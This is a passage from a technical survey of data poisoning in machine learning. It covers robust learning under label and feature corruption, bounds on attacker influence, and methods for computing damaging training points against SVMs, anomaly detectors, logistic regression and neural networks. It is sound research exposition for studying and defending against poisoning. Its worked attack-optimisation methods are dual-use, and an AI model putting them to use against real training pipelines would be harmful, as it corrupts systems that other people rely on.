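3. Otherwise it removes the points that lie furthest out along that direction, beyond where clean inputs would almost ever be.
4. It goes back to the first step with the remaining points.

A clean Gaussian input lies more than five units out along a given direction less than once in a million cases, so in this example the learner removes corrupted points almost exclusively. It doesn't have to find every corrupted point. Suppose the remaining ones add at most $v$ to the variance in any direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, they can then move the average by at most

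$$\sqrt{\eta\, v}$$

For η = 5% and $v$ = 1, the formula gives 0.22, about the same as the shift from flipping labels. The number of features no longer matters. But at a corruption rate of 0.01%, the formula gives 0.01, while label flipping moves the average along $u$ by 0.0008. To get closer to the label-only figure, the learner must tolerate less excess variance, which requires more precise knowledge of the clean variance.

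Three groups developed this idea for halfspaces. In 2009, Adam Klivans, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio published the first polynomial-time algorithms whose errors depended on the number of features $d$ only through powers of $\log d$. They removed outliers, estimated the degree-one Chow parameters and then found a halfspace that matched them. Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long reduced the error to a constant multiple of η with the staged algorithm that Shen later analysed. Diakonikolas and colleagues then achieved the same order of error under nasty noise for halfspaces that need not pass through the origin. The table follows Diakonikolas and colleagues' account of the earlier work.

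| Algorithm | Boundary and clean inputs | Attacker flips chosen labels | Attacker with random turns changes both | Attacker picks examples and changes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans, Long and Servedio | through the origin, uniform on a sphere | depends on powers of log $d$ | order of $\sqrt{\eta}\,\log(d/\eta)$ | not covered |
| Klivans, Long and Servedio | through the origin, log-concave | depends on powers of log $d$ | order of $\eta^{1/3}\log^2(d/\eta)$ | not covered |
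| Awasthi, Balcan and Long | through the origin, log-concave | order of η | order of η | not covered |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | any, Gaussian | order of η | order of η | order of η |

With 100 features and η = 0.01%, the formula for the sphere gives an error bound of about 14%, ignoring its constant factor. The formula for log-concave inputs gives a bound above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The two later algorithms guarantee an error of at most a fixed multiple of 0.01%. For them, control of features doesn't change how the error grows with η, but it could still make a sizeable difference to the constants, which are unstated.

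The algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues lowers the weight of outliers instead of deleting them. As Shen describes it, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and must keep most of the data, and the weighted variance must stay below a fixed limit in every direction close to the current guess. A solution exists because giving clean points weight 1 and all others weight 0 meets these conditions. The learner doesn't know which points are clean, but any other solution that meets the conditions also limits the damage. Shen extended this analysis to nasty noise, where the attacker can also distort the clean inputs by deleting some of them. In that extension, the learner can request fresh data in every stage, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for a learner that receives all its data at once.

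### One moved point against many flipped labels

For rules more complicated than a halfspace, the standard method under adversarial label noise fits a polynomial $p$ by minimizing the average of $|p(x) - y|$, then predicts the sign of $p(x)$. If some low-degree polynomial $p^*$ approximates the true rule well on clean inputs, its average loss stays low when a small fraction of the labels are flipped. Each flip changes the loss of $p^*$ on that example by at most 2, so flipping 5% of the labels raises the average loss by at most 0.1.

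*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains why this reasoning fails when the attacker controls features. A non-constant polynomial becomes arbitrarily large far from the origin. If $p^*$ has the term $0.1x^3$, that term is about 100 million at $x = 1{,}000$. One such point among 10,000 examples raises the average loss of $p^*$ by about 10,000, so the learner will prefer another polynomial that fits the clean data badly. According to the paper, researchers widely believed that low-degree approximation protected only against label noise.

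The remedy generalises the variance check. The learner uses a reference sample of clean, unlabelled inputs to look for a low-degree polynomial that is small on average over the reference sample but large on average over the training inputs. It then chooses a cut-off that the polynomial exceeds much more often on training inputs than on reference inputs, removes the training inputs above the cut-off, and repeats until no such polynomial remains. This choice of cut-off limits the share of clean points among those removed. After this filtering, the usual polynomial fit achieves an error close to 2η.

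The filtering adds little to the running time for some classes. One example is regions enclosed by $k$ flat boundaries, with Gaussian inputs and fixed accuracy. The known algorithm for label noise takes time $d^{O(\log k)}$, and Klivans and colleagues match this when the attacker also controls features. The previous algorithm for that attacker had a weaker error guarantee, about 4η, and an exponent that grew with $k^6$, which is a million for ten boundaries.

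By September 2026, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues had reduced the error of efficient algorithms from 2η to about η, the limit for randomised rules when the learner knows the distribution. Nobody had previously done this even for a single halfspace with Gaussian inputs. In each round, their algorithm uses a weighted vote among candidate rules as its classifier. It then shifts weight towards candidates that, if true, would give the classifier an error greater than the corruption they imply, and filters the data again. It finally outputs the classifier from a randomly chosen round. The true rule implies corruption of at most about η, so the average error over the rounds can't be much higher than η.

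For Gaussian inputs, the same paper concludes that in the statistical query framework, any reasonable class that can be learned efficiently under adversarial label noise can also be learned efficiently under nasty noise. But feature control can make learning much slower. If τ is the allowed error above η and a polynomial of degree ℓ suffices, the general result raises the exponent of the running time from the order of ℓ to the order of $\ell^2/\tau^4$. With ℓ = 4 and τ = 0.1, the exponent rises from 4 to 160,000, ignoring constants. For several common classes, including halfspaces, a more specialised analysis nearly eliminates this increase. Learning a single halfspace still takes time of roughly $d^{1/\tau^2}$, an exponent of about 100 at τ = 0.1, so these results concern what is possible in principle.

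All of these filters compare the training inputs with a reference that the attacker hasn't touched. The training inputs can serve as that reference if the attacker changes only labels, but the learner needs a separate source of clean inputs if the attacker edits features. These inputs don't need labels, so they may be cheap to collect, but a web scrape that the attacker can reach would not be a safe source.

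### How much is it worth to pick the examples?

Blanc and colleagues compared malicious noise with nasty noise for efficient algorithms. Both adversaries control features and labels, so the comparison measures the value of picking which examples to corrupt, not the value of feature control.

If the learner has to cope with any distribution of inputs, picking the examples adds only a limited amount of error. Blanc and colleagues showed that an efficient learner with error ε under malicious noise can be turned into an efficient learner under nasty noise with an error of about

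$$\varepsilon(1-\eta) + \eta$$

The nasty adversary's extra power comes largely from deleting honest examples, which amounts to changing the input distribution. A learner that works for every distribution also works for the changed one, and the added η in its error accounts for the deleted inputs. At η = 5%, the best error a deterministic learner can achieve rises from 5.3% under malicious noise to 10%, the 2η limit, under nasty noise.

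The result is very different for a learner designed for one fixed distribution. For any ratio $r$, however large, Blanc and colleagues constructed a class that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/$r$. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

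The construction hides a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, in the training data. Some inputs have labels that reveal the bits of the codeword, with many inputs for each bit. The labels of all other inputs look random to anyone who doesn't know a key derived from the codeword. Because the codewords contain very few ones, an adversary who picks which examples to corrupt needs only a small budget to change every label that reveals a one to zero. The learner then sees only zeros in the labels that should reveal the codeword, whatever the codeword was.

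An adversary with random turns can't remove the honest examples, but only add others that contradict them. A learner that receives both answers for the same bit detects the interference and treats the bit as missing. Even when many bits are missing, the code lets the learner narrow the possibilities to a short list, and the learner can test each entry on the remaining inputs.

The successful attack in this construction changes only labels. For this class, an attacker who chooses which labels to flip is therefore far more dangerous to efficient learners than one who controls features but can corrupt only randomly selected examples. But Blanc and colleagues call the class artificial and leave open how large the gap is for natural classes.

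They also found that the gap is small for a broad group of algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding both $(x, 1)$ and $(x, -1)$ to the training set doesn't affect their output. One example is an algorithm that uses only averages of some function of the features multiplied by the label, since the two contradictory examples cancel out. If such an algorithm works under malicious noise at rate η, an efficient learner exists for nasty noise at any rate below η/2, with almost the same error and on the same distribution.

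The factor of two arises because an adversary that can only add examples needs two of them to imitate one replacement. To replace an honest example $(x, y)$, it adds $(x, -y)$ to cancel the original, then adds the example it wants instead. The cancelling example requires control of the features, because the adversary must submit exactly that $x$. Against these algorithms, an attacker that controls features can therefore make up for random turns by doubling its budget. Blanc and colleagues proved, again assuming one-way functions exist, that no general conversion can improve on the factor of two.

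## Why do altered features move a trained model further than flipped labels?

Practical learners usually adjust a model's parameters, a list of numbers θ, to reduce a loss that varies gradually with θ, rather than searching for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. For each example, the gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; x, y)$ points in the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest, and its length gives the steepness of the rise. Gradient descent averages these gradients over the training examples and moves θ a small step in the opposite direction. Each example therefore pushes the parameters towards values that fit it better, and a poisoned example can influence the model only through this push.

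Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, has a particularly simple gradient. The model gives the label 1 a probability of $\sigma(\theta^\top x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and gives the label −1 the remaining probability. The gradient of its loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; x, y) = -y\,\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)\,x$$

The factor $\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the label $-y$, so an example that the model already fits well barely changes the model's parameters.

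Suppose a model assigns 88% probability to an example's correct label, $y = 1$. The example's gradient is then $-0.12\,x$. If an attacker flips the label, the gradient becomes $0.88\,x$. The difference is exactly $x$ whatever the model's parameters, because the probabilities of the two labels always add up to 1. An attacker who can only change labels can choose which ones to flip, but each flip changes the gradient by a feature vector already in the dataset.

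An attacker who writes the features chooses that vector. The example pushes θ parallel to $x$. As long as the model gives the poisoned label a low probability, the size of the push is about the length of $x$, so a point 1,000 times as far from the origin can push 1,000 times as hard. Distance doesn't help if the point lies on the side of the boundary that matches its label, because the model then fits it almost perfectly. At θ = 0, every example has the gradient $-\tfrac{1}{2}\,y\,x$, so the first step of training depends on the average of $y_i x_i$, which a single distant point tilted in the halfspace example.

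*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) compares the poison gradients of published attacks with the clean gradients in length and direction. It predicts that indiscriminate attacks by someone who knows the model and its training data will produce long poison gradients that point directly against the clean ones.

### One point against 99

The size of the advantage is easy to calculate for a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, that a learner fits by least squares. The slope that minimises the total squared error is

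$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Take 99 clean points with $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ and $y = x$, plus one point that the attacker controls. Without an attack, the fitted line has slope 1.

| Controlled point | Calculation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| honest: $x = 1$, $y = 1$ | 100/100 | 1 |
| label flipped: $x = 1$, $y = -1$ | 98/100 | 0.98 |
| moved: $x = 10$, $y = -1$ | 89/199 | 0.45 |
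| moved further: $x = 100$, $y = -1$ | −1/10,099 | −0.0001 |

One point at $x = 100$ removes the relationship between $x$ and $y$ almost completely. An attacker would need to flip 50 of the 100 labels to do the same.

Altered features move the model further because they affect the gradient twice. For half the squared error, the gradient of one point is $(\theta x - y)\,x$, so $x$ both enlarges the error and multiplies it. At the original slope of 1, the flipped point has a gradient of 2 and the point at $x = 100$ has one of 10,100. The 99 clean points together have a gradient of $99(\theta - 1)$, which is zero at the start and grows in magnitude only as the slope moves away from 1. Training stops when the gradients sum to zero. With the distant point in the data, that happens near a slope of zero, where the gradients of the poisoned point and the clean points have opposite signs and magnitudes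 of about 99.

Now suppose the learner rejects any $x$ outside the range from −1 to 1. The attacker can still choose both $x$ and $y$, but the best choice is $x = 1$, $y = -1$ (or its mirror image), which gives 0.98 again. Controlling the features as well as the label therefore gives the attacker no advantage here. The advantage of altering features comes entirely from how far the learner lets the attacker move them.

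The range of allowed labels also matters. If $y$ must be 1 or −1, the attacker can reduce the slope to zero but barely reverse it, since the lowest slope that any single $x$ can produce is about −0.0025. If $y$ is unrestricted, the point $x = 100$, $y = -100$ gives a slope of −0.98. But a label-only attacker can then do the same, because with $x$ kept at 1, $y = -99$ gives a slope of 0 and $y = -199$ gives −1. Label-only attackers can therefore also move a regression model far when the response has no limits, but they can't do this to a classifier with a short list of labels.

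### The role of the loss

A distant point has this influence only because fitting it greatly reduces the learner's loss. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, consider this the key weakness of the convex losses that learners minimise in place of the error rate. These losses have no upper limit, so an attacker can make the loss on a few poisoned points very large. A learner with unlimited time could avoid this by minimising the error rate directly. Each point would then count as at most one mistake, wherever it lay, which is why editing features didn't raise such a learner's worst-case error in the previous section.

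A loss that levels off would limit the influence of distant points and still allow gradient descent. But such a loss isn't convex, so it can have several local minima, and Koh and colleagues warn that an attacker could try to steer training towards a bad one.

### Two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that, for some common models, an attacker does not need to spread the poison over many different places even if the learner does restrict the features. Their theorem covers logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,\theta^\top x)$. Both models have two classes and a regulariser, a penalty on large parameters. The defender first discards every point that fails its checks, and the points that would pass form the feasible set. For each class, this set must be convex, meaning that it contains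 every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Under these conditions, an attacker can reproduce the parameters that any set of poisoned points would give by using copies of at most two distinct points, one per class, with no more points in total.

For the SVM, the proof goes as follows:

1. Training ends at the parameters $\hat\theta$ where all the gradients balance. With λ for the strength of the regulariser, this means
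$$\lambda\hat\theta + \sum_{\text{clean}}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\hat\theta; x, y) + \sum_{\text{poison}}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\hat\theta; x, y) = 0$$
The regularised loss has only one lowest point, so any other poison with the same gradient sum at $\hat\theta$ leads to the same model.
2. A poisoned point with label 1 has the gradient $-x$ if $\hat\theta^\top x$ is below 1, and zero if it is above 1. The attacker can drop the points with zero gradient. (Points exactly at 1 need slightly more care.)
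3. Suppose $m$ points with label 1 remain, and their average is $\bar x$. Their gradients add up to $-m\bar x$. The average also satisfies $\hat\theta^\top \bar x < 1$ and lies in the feasible set, because that set is convex. So $m$ copies of $\bar x$ have the same gradient sum as the original points.
4. The same argument replaces all the points with label −1 by copies of their own average.

In logistic regression, the attacker has to use a weighted average, because points differ in how strongly they affect the model. Suppose the final model gives two poisoned points their assigned label with probabilities of 50% and 12%. Their weights are 0.5 and 0.88. The single point that replaces them lies 64% of the way from the first to the second, and the attacker needs about 1.77 copies of it. The theorem allows fractional copies, which a real attacker would have to round. For an SVM with $k$ classes,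 Koh and colleagues proved a similar result with $k(k-1)$ distinct points, or 90 for ten classes.

The theorem reduces the number of distinct poisoned points but not the total number of poisoned examples. An attacker who needed 300 poisoned examples may still need 300, all placed at two points. The attacker must also control the features. Someone who can change only labels can't submit the average of 50 different emails, because that average is generally not in the dataset.

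Some of the conditions hold only approximately in practice. A filter that removes points too far from the average of their class leaves a convex set, but word counts don't form one, since averaging two emails can give a fractional count. Real filters also adapt to the data they receive, so replacing the poison can change which points pass. Koh and colleagues argue that this change usually helps the attacker. For example, many nearly identical points can pass a filter that compares each point with its nearest neighbours.

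The proof also gives a limit on the attack. For the SVM, no poisoned point can have a gradient longer than its feature vector. If the longest feasible vector has length $R$, then $n_p$ poisoned points can contribute a total gradient of length at most $n_p R$. Halving $R$ therefore has the same effect on this limit as halving $n_p$.

### Which gradients can each attacker reach?

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) compares attackers by the set of gradients each can produce at a given moment in training. These sets are nested. The largest contains every possible vector and belongs to an attacker who can send gradients directly, as a participant in federated learning might. The second contains the gradients of all possible data points, and the third contains those of all feasible points. The smallest contains the gradients an attacker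 can produce by relabelling existing examples.

Softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for several classes, makes these sets concrete. The model has one vector of parameters per class and gives class $j$ a probability $p_j$. For a single example, the gradient for the parameters of class $j$ is

$$(p_j - T_j)\,x$$

where $T_j$ is 1 for the class that the label names and 0 for all others. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels, ten classes and one constant term per class, the model has 7,850 parameters.

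| Attacker | Gradients within reach |
|---|---|
| sends gradients directly | any list of 7,850 numbers |
| submits any features and label | $(p_j - T_j)\,x$ for any $x$; for each pixel, the ten entries add up to zero |
| submits feasible features and label | the same, but only for valid images |
| changes labels only | ten possibilities for each image it controls |

An attacker who can only flip labels cannot make continuous changes. The image fixes $x$ and the model fixes the probabilities, so a new label only moves the 1 in $T$ to another class. Control over more images gives the attacker more combinations to choose from, even if the limit on total flips stays the same. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that this explains their finding that broad access to the data often does more harm than permission to flip many labels in a small part of it.

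They also scaled every image to the same length, as many systems do, so no example could gain influence by being longer. The attacker's gradients were then on average less than 3% longer than those of honest participants, so a defence that checks only for unusually long gradients would probably miss them. Scaling removes one advantage of editing features, control over length, but the attacker still chooses the direction. Direction alone can have a large effect when there are many features, as in the earlier Gaussian example, where the poisoned points had normal length.

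### Can data achieve what arbitrary gradients can?

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, under certain conditions, an attacker who can only submit data can push the learner to the same final model as one who can send arbitrary gradients. Researchers call the second attacker, who looks much stronger, "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for components that fail in unpredictable ways.

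They studied personalised federated learning, in which each user has a model of their own and a server maintains a shared one. A penalty, for example λ times the squared distance between the two, keeps each user's model close to the shared model. The attacker is one of the users and wants the shared model to end up at a target $\theta^*$. Suppose it can achieve this by sending gradients, and that these gradients settle down to a fixed vector $g$. If the attacker's own model were $\theta_a$, the penalty would contribute a gradient of $2\lambda(\theta^* - \theta_a)$ at the target. The attacker can make this equal to $g$ by choosing

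$$\theta_a = \theta^* - \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

The attacker then needs only a dataset from which the system will learn $\theta_a$ as the attacker's model. To build one, it can draw ordinary inputs at random and label them according to $\theta_a$. With enough of this data, the attacker can bring the shared model as close to the target as it wishes.

The proof requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and a gradient attack that converges. It also requires that any user who submits enough data consistent with some model will obtain approximately that model, whatever the other users submit. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that linear and logistic regression can meet this requirement if each user's loss is a sum over examples, so that more data has more influence. The theorem sets no limit on how much data the attacker may submit.

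This construction changes only the labels, so in this setting a label-only attacker with an unlimited supply of inputs can reach the same shared models as one who sends arbitrary gradients. An attacker who also controls the features needs fewer poisoned points. For linear regression with the squared penalty, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that a single point is enough to reach any target. The length of its feature vector grows in proportion to the number of users $N$, and its response grows with $N^2$. With 1,000 users, and ignoring constants, the features would be about 1,000 times their normal size and the response about a million times. The attacker could avoid such a conspicuous input by submitting about a million points with features of normal length.

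Farhadkhani and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits shows a similar trade-off. The target model labels every digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. Against ten honest users with 60,000 images in total, 2,000 poisoned points (3.2% of the combined data) were enough. The attacker placed these points close to where $\theta_a$ gives all ten labels equal probability, since labels there reveal most about the position of its boundaries. But some of the resulting images had pixel values outside the valid range. With only valid images, the attack took about 100,000 points, even against just two honest users. The researchers also started training near the expected solution because convergence was slow, so the experiment confirms that the poisoned loss has its minimum near the target, but not that ordinary training would reach it quickly.

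The theorem doesn't extend to whole neural networks, because their losses aren't convex. Different parameters can also compute the same function, for example after two neurons swap places, so "the attacker's model" isn't well defined. Farhadkhani and colleagues froze the earlier layers of a network and attacked only the last one. They submitted the numbers that enter this layer rather than images, and acknowledged that this isn't quite data poisoning.

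Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, attacked whole networks with actual images. At every training step, their attacker sees the current parameters, computes a harmful gradient and searches for images and labels whose gradient comes close to it. The search method comes from privacy research, where an eavesdropper reconstructs someone's training images from the gradients they send. That search has a solution because a real image produced the gradient, whereas a malicious gradient may not correspond to any image. Each image in this experiment consists of 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters in a typical network, so images probably can't produce most gradients.

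Even so, poisoned images with valid pixel values broke training in three out of four runs when they made up 1% of each batch and the learner used plain gradient descent on small batches. At the same 1%, attackers who sent gradients directly reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, even when the learner used Adam, a popular training method that rescales the gradients. Against Adam, poisoned images mainly slowed training. With 20% poison, the network took between 17 and 34 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy of 61% to 63%, compared with four passes to reach 67% without an attack.

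Bouaziz and colleagues also varied the constraints on the poisoned images. The attack was strongest when the images could contain any numbers, weaker when the pixel values had to be valid, and weaker still when each poisoned image had to stay close to a real one. This agrees with the least-squares example, in which the attacker's advantage disappeared once $x$ had to stay between −1 and 1.

All these results for neural networks depend on an attacker who can see the parameters and submit new poison at every step. Most poisoners have to submit their data before training begins, so they must predict how it will affect the final parameters.

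## How are the most damaging training points computed?

The search for the most harmful poison can be written as an optimisation problem. Let $D$ be the clean training data, $D_p$ the poisoned points and $V$ a validation set, which consists of clean examples that stand in for the test data. With $L(S, \theta)$ for the loss of a model with parameters θ on a dataset $S$, the attacker wants to solve

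$$\max_{D_p}\; L\big(V, \hat\theta(D_p)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(D_p) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L\big(D\cup D_p,\, \theta\big)$$

Finding the most damaging training points is a bilevel problem, in which the attacker chooses the poison (the outer problem) and the learner trains on the poisoned data (the inner problem). Changing a poisoned point also changes the model that the attacker uses to judge it, so the only sure way to evaluate a candidate is to train on it. Even if every pixel of a 28 × 28 image could only be black or white, there would be about $10^{236}$ candidates for a single poisoned point, each requiring its own training run. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, note that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general.

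Most published attacks therefore settle for gradient ascent. They start from some point $x$ and repeatedly move it in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest. By the chain rule, that direction is

$$\frac{\partial L(V,\hat\theta)}{\partial x} = \left(\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta L(V,\hat\theta)$$

The second factor is an ordinary gradient. The first is harder to compute because it measures how the trained parameters respond to a small change in one training point. For very simple learners, the attacker can avoid computing it.

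### Dragging the centre of an anomaly detector

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that raises an alarm for any input further than a radius $r$ from a centre $c$, the average of its $n$ training points. The detector keeps learning from the inputs it accepts. The attacker knows the detector's current state and wants it to accept a particular exploit that lies outside the radius. The training data has no labels, so the attacker can only choose the features of the inputs they send.

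Each poisoned input must itself lie within the radius, or the detector would reject it. The best one lies exactly on the edge, on the straight line from the centre towards the exploit. Kloft and Laskov proved that repeating this step is optimal for two versions of the detector. If the detector remembers every input, each new one counts for less, and $i$ poisoned inputs can move the centre by at most

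$$\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)\ \text{radii}$$

Moving the centre by one radius takes about $1.7n$ inputs, and moving it by three takes $19n$. A detector that must adapt to changing traffic can't retain every input. If it fixes the weight of each new input at $1/n$, then $i$ inputs move the centre by $i/n$ radii, so moving it by three radii takes only $3n$ inputs. The same holds on average if each new input replaces a random old one.

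The calculation is harder when each new input replaces its nearest neighbour in the training set. The attacker then has to decide which training point $x_i$ to push out. With $a$ for the direction of the exploit, the attacker maximises

$$(x - x_i)\cdot a$$

while keeping $x$ inside the radius and closer to $x_i$ than to any other training point. The condition that $x$ is closer to $x_i$ than to $x_j$ turns out to be linear in $x$, since the term $x\cdot x$ appears on both sides and cancels. Only the radius gives a quadratic constraint. The result is a linear program with one quadratic constraint, which standard software solves quickly. The attacker solves it once for each of the $n$ training points and uses the best answer. This gives the best single step, though not necessarily the best sequence of steps.

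In simulations with 100 training points and between 2 and 100 features, this attack moved the centre at a steady rate that rose with the number of features. Kloft and Laskov then tested it on recorded web traffic, using exploits from 20 classes and 250 training requests. Every attack succeeded with at most 35% as many poisoned requests as training requests. The optimal feature vectors often didn't match any real request, so Kloft and Laskov approximated them by combining existing requests, and the centre moved about half as fast as the formula $i/n$ predicts.

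These results assume that the attacker supplies all of the new traffic. If the attacker supplies only a share η, honest traffic pulls the centre back. Suppose the centre has moved by $d$ radii. A poisoned input pushes it on by $1/n$ of a radius and an honest one pulls it back by $d/n$ on average, so it comes to rest where

$$\eta = (1-\eta)\,d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can't move the centre by more than 5.3% of a radius on average, however long the attack lasts. The formula for this limit also gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee under malicious noise. Kloft and Laskov calculated that their 20 exploits would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They simulated the one that needed 15.2%, and it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

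The formula assumes that the detector always accepts honest inputs. Once the centre has moved, the detector may reject some of them, which weakens their pull on the centre. Kloft and Laskov propose switching off learning when the false alarm rate passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5%, an attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 5.8% of a radius.

### Moving one point against a support vector machine

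A support vector machine has no simple formula for its parameters. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* instead computes how they respond to a small movement of the poisoned point. A trained SVM scores an input by

$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, y_j\, (x_j\cdot x) + b$$

where each training point has a weight $\alpha_j$ between 0 and a fixed maximum. The optimality conditions divide the training points into three groups. Points that the model classifies correctly by a comfortable margin have a weight of 0. Points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary have the maximum weight. The rest lie exactly on the margin, where $y_j f(x_j) = 1$, and have weights in between.

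When the poisoned point moves slightly, the scores of the points on the margin change, so the SVM has to adjust their weights and the offset $b$ to keep them all on the margin. This requirement gives a system of linear equations, with one unknown for each point on the margin and one for the offset. Its solution gives the derivative that the attacker needs.

The calculation is valid only while no point changes groups, so the attack takes small steps of fixed length and updates the SVM after each one. It starts with a copy of a point from one class, labelled as the other. The choice of starting point matters because a poisoned point that the model fits too well gets a weight of 0 and no longer affects the model. For a linear SVM, the attacker must also limit the size of the features, because the validation loss would otherwise keep rising as the point moved away.

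Biggio and his co-authors tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with an ordinary digit whose label had been flipped, so the later increase in error came entirely from changing the pixels. In one run, a 7 labeled as a 1 gradually lost its bend and came to resemble a 1. The results varied a lot between random samples, as expected with so few training images.

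### Differentiating the optimality conditions

The same idea works for other learners with a convex loss. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta L(D\cup D_p,\, \hat\theta) = 0$$

This must remain true when $x$ changes. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to θ, and let $M$ describe how the gradient changes with $x$ when θ stays the same. Differentiating the equation gives

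$$H\,\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial x} + M = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial x} = -H^{-1}M$$

The least-squares example from the previous section is small enough to check by hand. It has 99 clean points with $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ and $y = x$, plus one poisoned point with $y = -1$. Here $H = 99 + x^2$ and $M = 2\hat\theta x + 1$. If the poisoned point starts at $x = 1$, the slope is 0.98 and the derivative is −2.96/100, or −0.0296. Moving the point to $x = 1.1$ should lower the slope by about 0.003, and refitting the line gives 0.977. From there, small steps of gradient ascent would take the point to about $x = 198$, where the slope is just below zero.

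A search that starts at $x = -0.3$ with the same label instead stops at $x = -0.5$, where the slope is 1.0025 and any small move weakens the attack. The outer problem can have such poor local maxima even when the learner's problem is convex, so the damaging points that gradient ascent finds may not be the most damaging ones.

Mei and Zhu turned this method into a general framework. They replace the inner problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) optimality conditions, which leaves a single constrained optimisation problem. The learner must be convex, because otherwise a model with zero gradient may not be the best one. The attacker's changes must also be continuous.

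Their attacker has a target parameter vector and incurs a penalty for every change to the data, which grows with the square of the change's size. In two of their experiments, the attacker could alter the features of all training examples but none of the labels. In the first, an SVM learned to predict the quality of 1,600 wines from 11 measurements, and the attacker wanted it to rely on alcohol content alone. The computed attack reached this goal with a penalty of 370, compared with 515 for moving each wine to the nearest point that fitted the target model. In the second, the attacker wanted a logistic regression spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The computed attack had a penalty of 232, whereas removing the word from all 4,601 emails would have had a penalty of 390. The attack mostly changed the word's frequency, raising it in legitimate mail and lowering it in spam.

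Both costs measure the total change to a dataset the attacker can edit freely, so they don't show how much an attacker could do with a few examples.

### Running the training backwards

Computing $-H^{-1}M$ directly is impractical for large models. A network with 450,000 parameters has a Hessian with about 200 billion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. An iterative method called conjugate gradients can avoid computing the full matrix. But the formula still assumes that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, and people usually stop training neural networks before that.

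Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, dropped this assumption by treating training as a fixed number of steps $T$. With γ for the step size, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta L(D\cup D_p,\, \theta_t)$$

The final parameters are then an explicit function of the poisoned point, even if training is incomplete. The attacker can differentiate this function one step at a time:

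1. Train the model for $T$ steps and compute the gradient of the validation loss at the final parameters.
2. Go back one step and work out how much of that gradient came through the poisoned point's effect on the step.
3. Add this contribution to a running total and pass the rest of the gradient back to the step before.
4. Repeat until the first step. The total is the direction in which to move the poisoned point.

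Going back through training requires the parameters at every step, and storing them all would take too much memory for a large model. The method instead recovers them in reverse order, adding back what each update subtracted. This requires a training procedure whose updates are smooth and reversible, as in gradient descent with a fixed step size.

A short training run can give a useful direction. In the line example, suppose the learner starts at a slope of zero and uses the average loss with γ = 0.1. The derivative is −0.0207 after 20 steps and −0.0293 after 60, compared with −0.0296 for the fully trained model. Muñoz-González and colleagues used between 60 and 200 steps in their main experiments.

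With 100 training emails, the attack raised the error of two linear spam filters to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. A small neural network's error reached 25%. For logistic regression trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, fewer than 6% poisoned points almost doubled the error. In a variant meant to make the model read 8s as 3s, fewer than 4% poisoned points raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%, with little effect on the other digits.

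The method could also handle a convolutional network, the type of neural network commonly used for images, but ten poisoned images among 1,000 increased its error only slightly. Under the same conditions, the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%, while randomly flipping the labels of ten images raised it to 2.1%.

### Neural networks at a budget of 3%

These experiments used small training sets, partly because the attacks optimise poisoned points one by one. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) developed an attack that could handle full datasets. They describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader (here the attacker) moves first, knowing that a follower (the learner) will respond in its own best interest.

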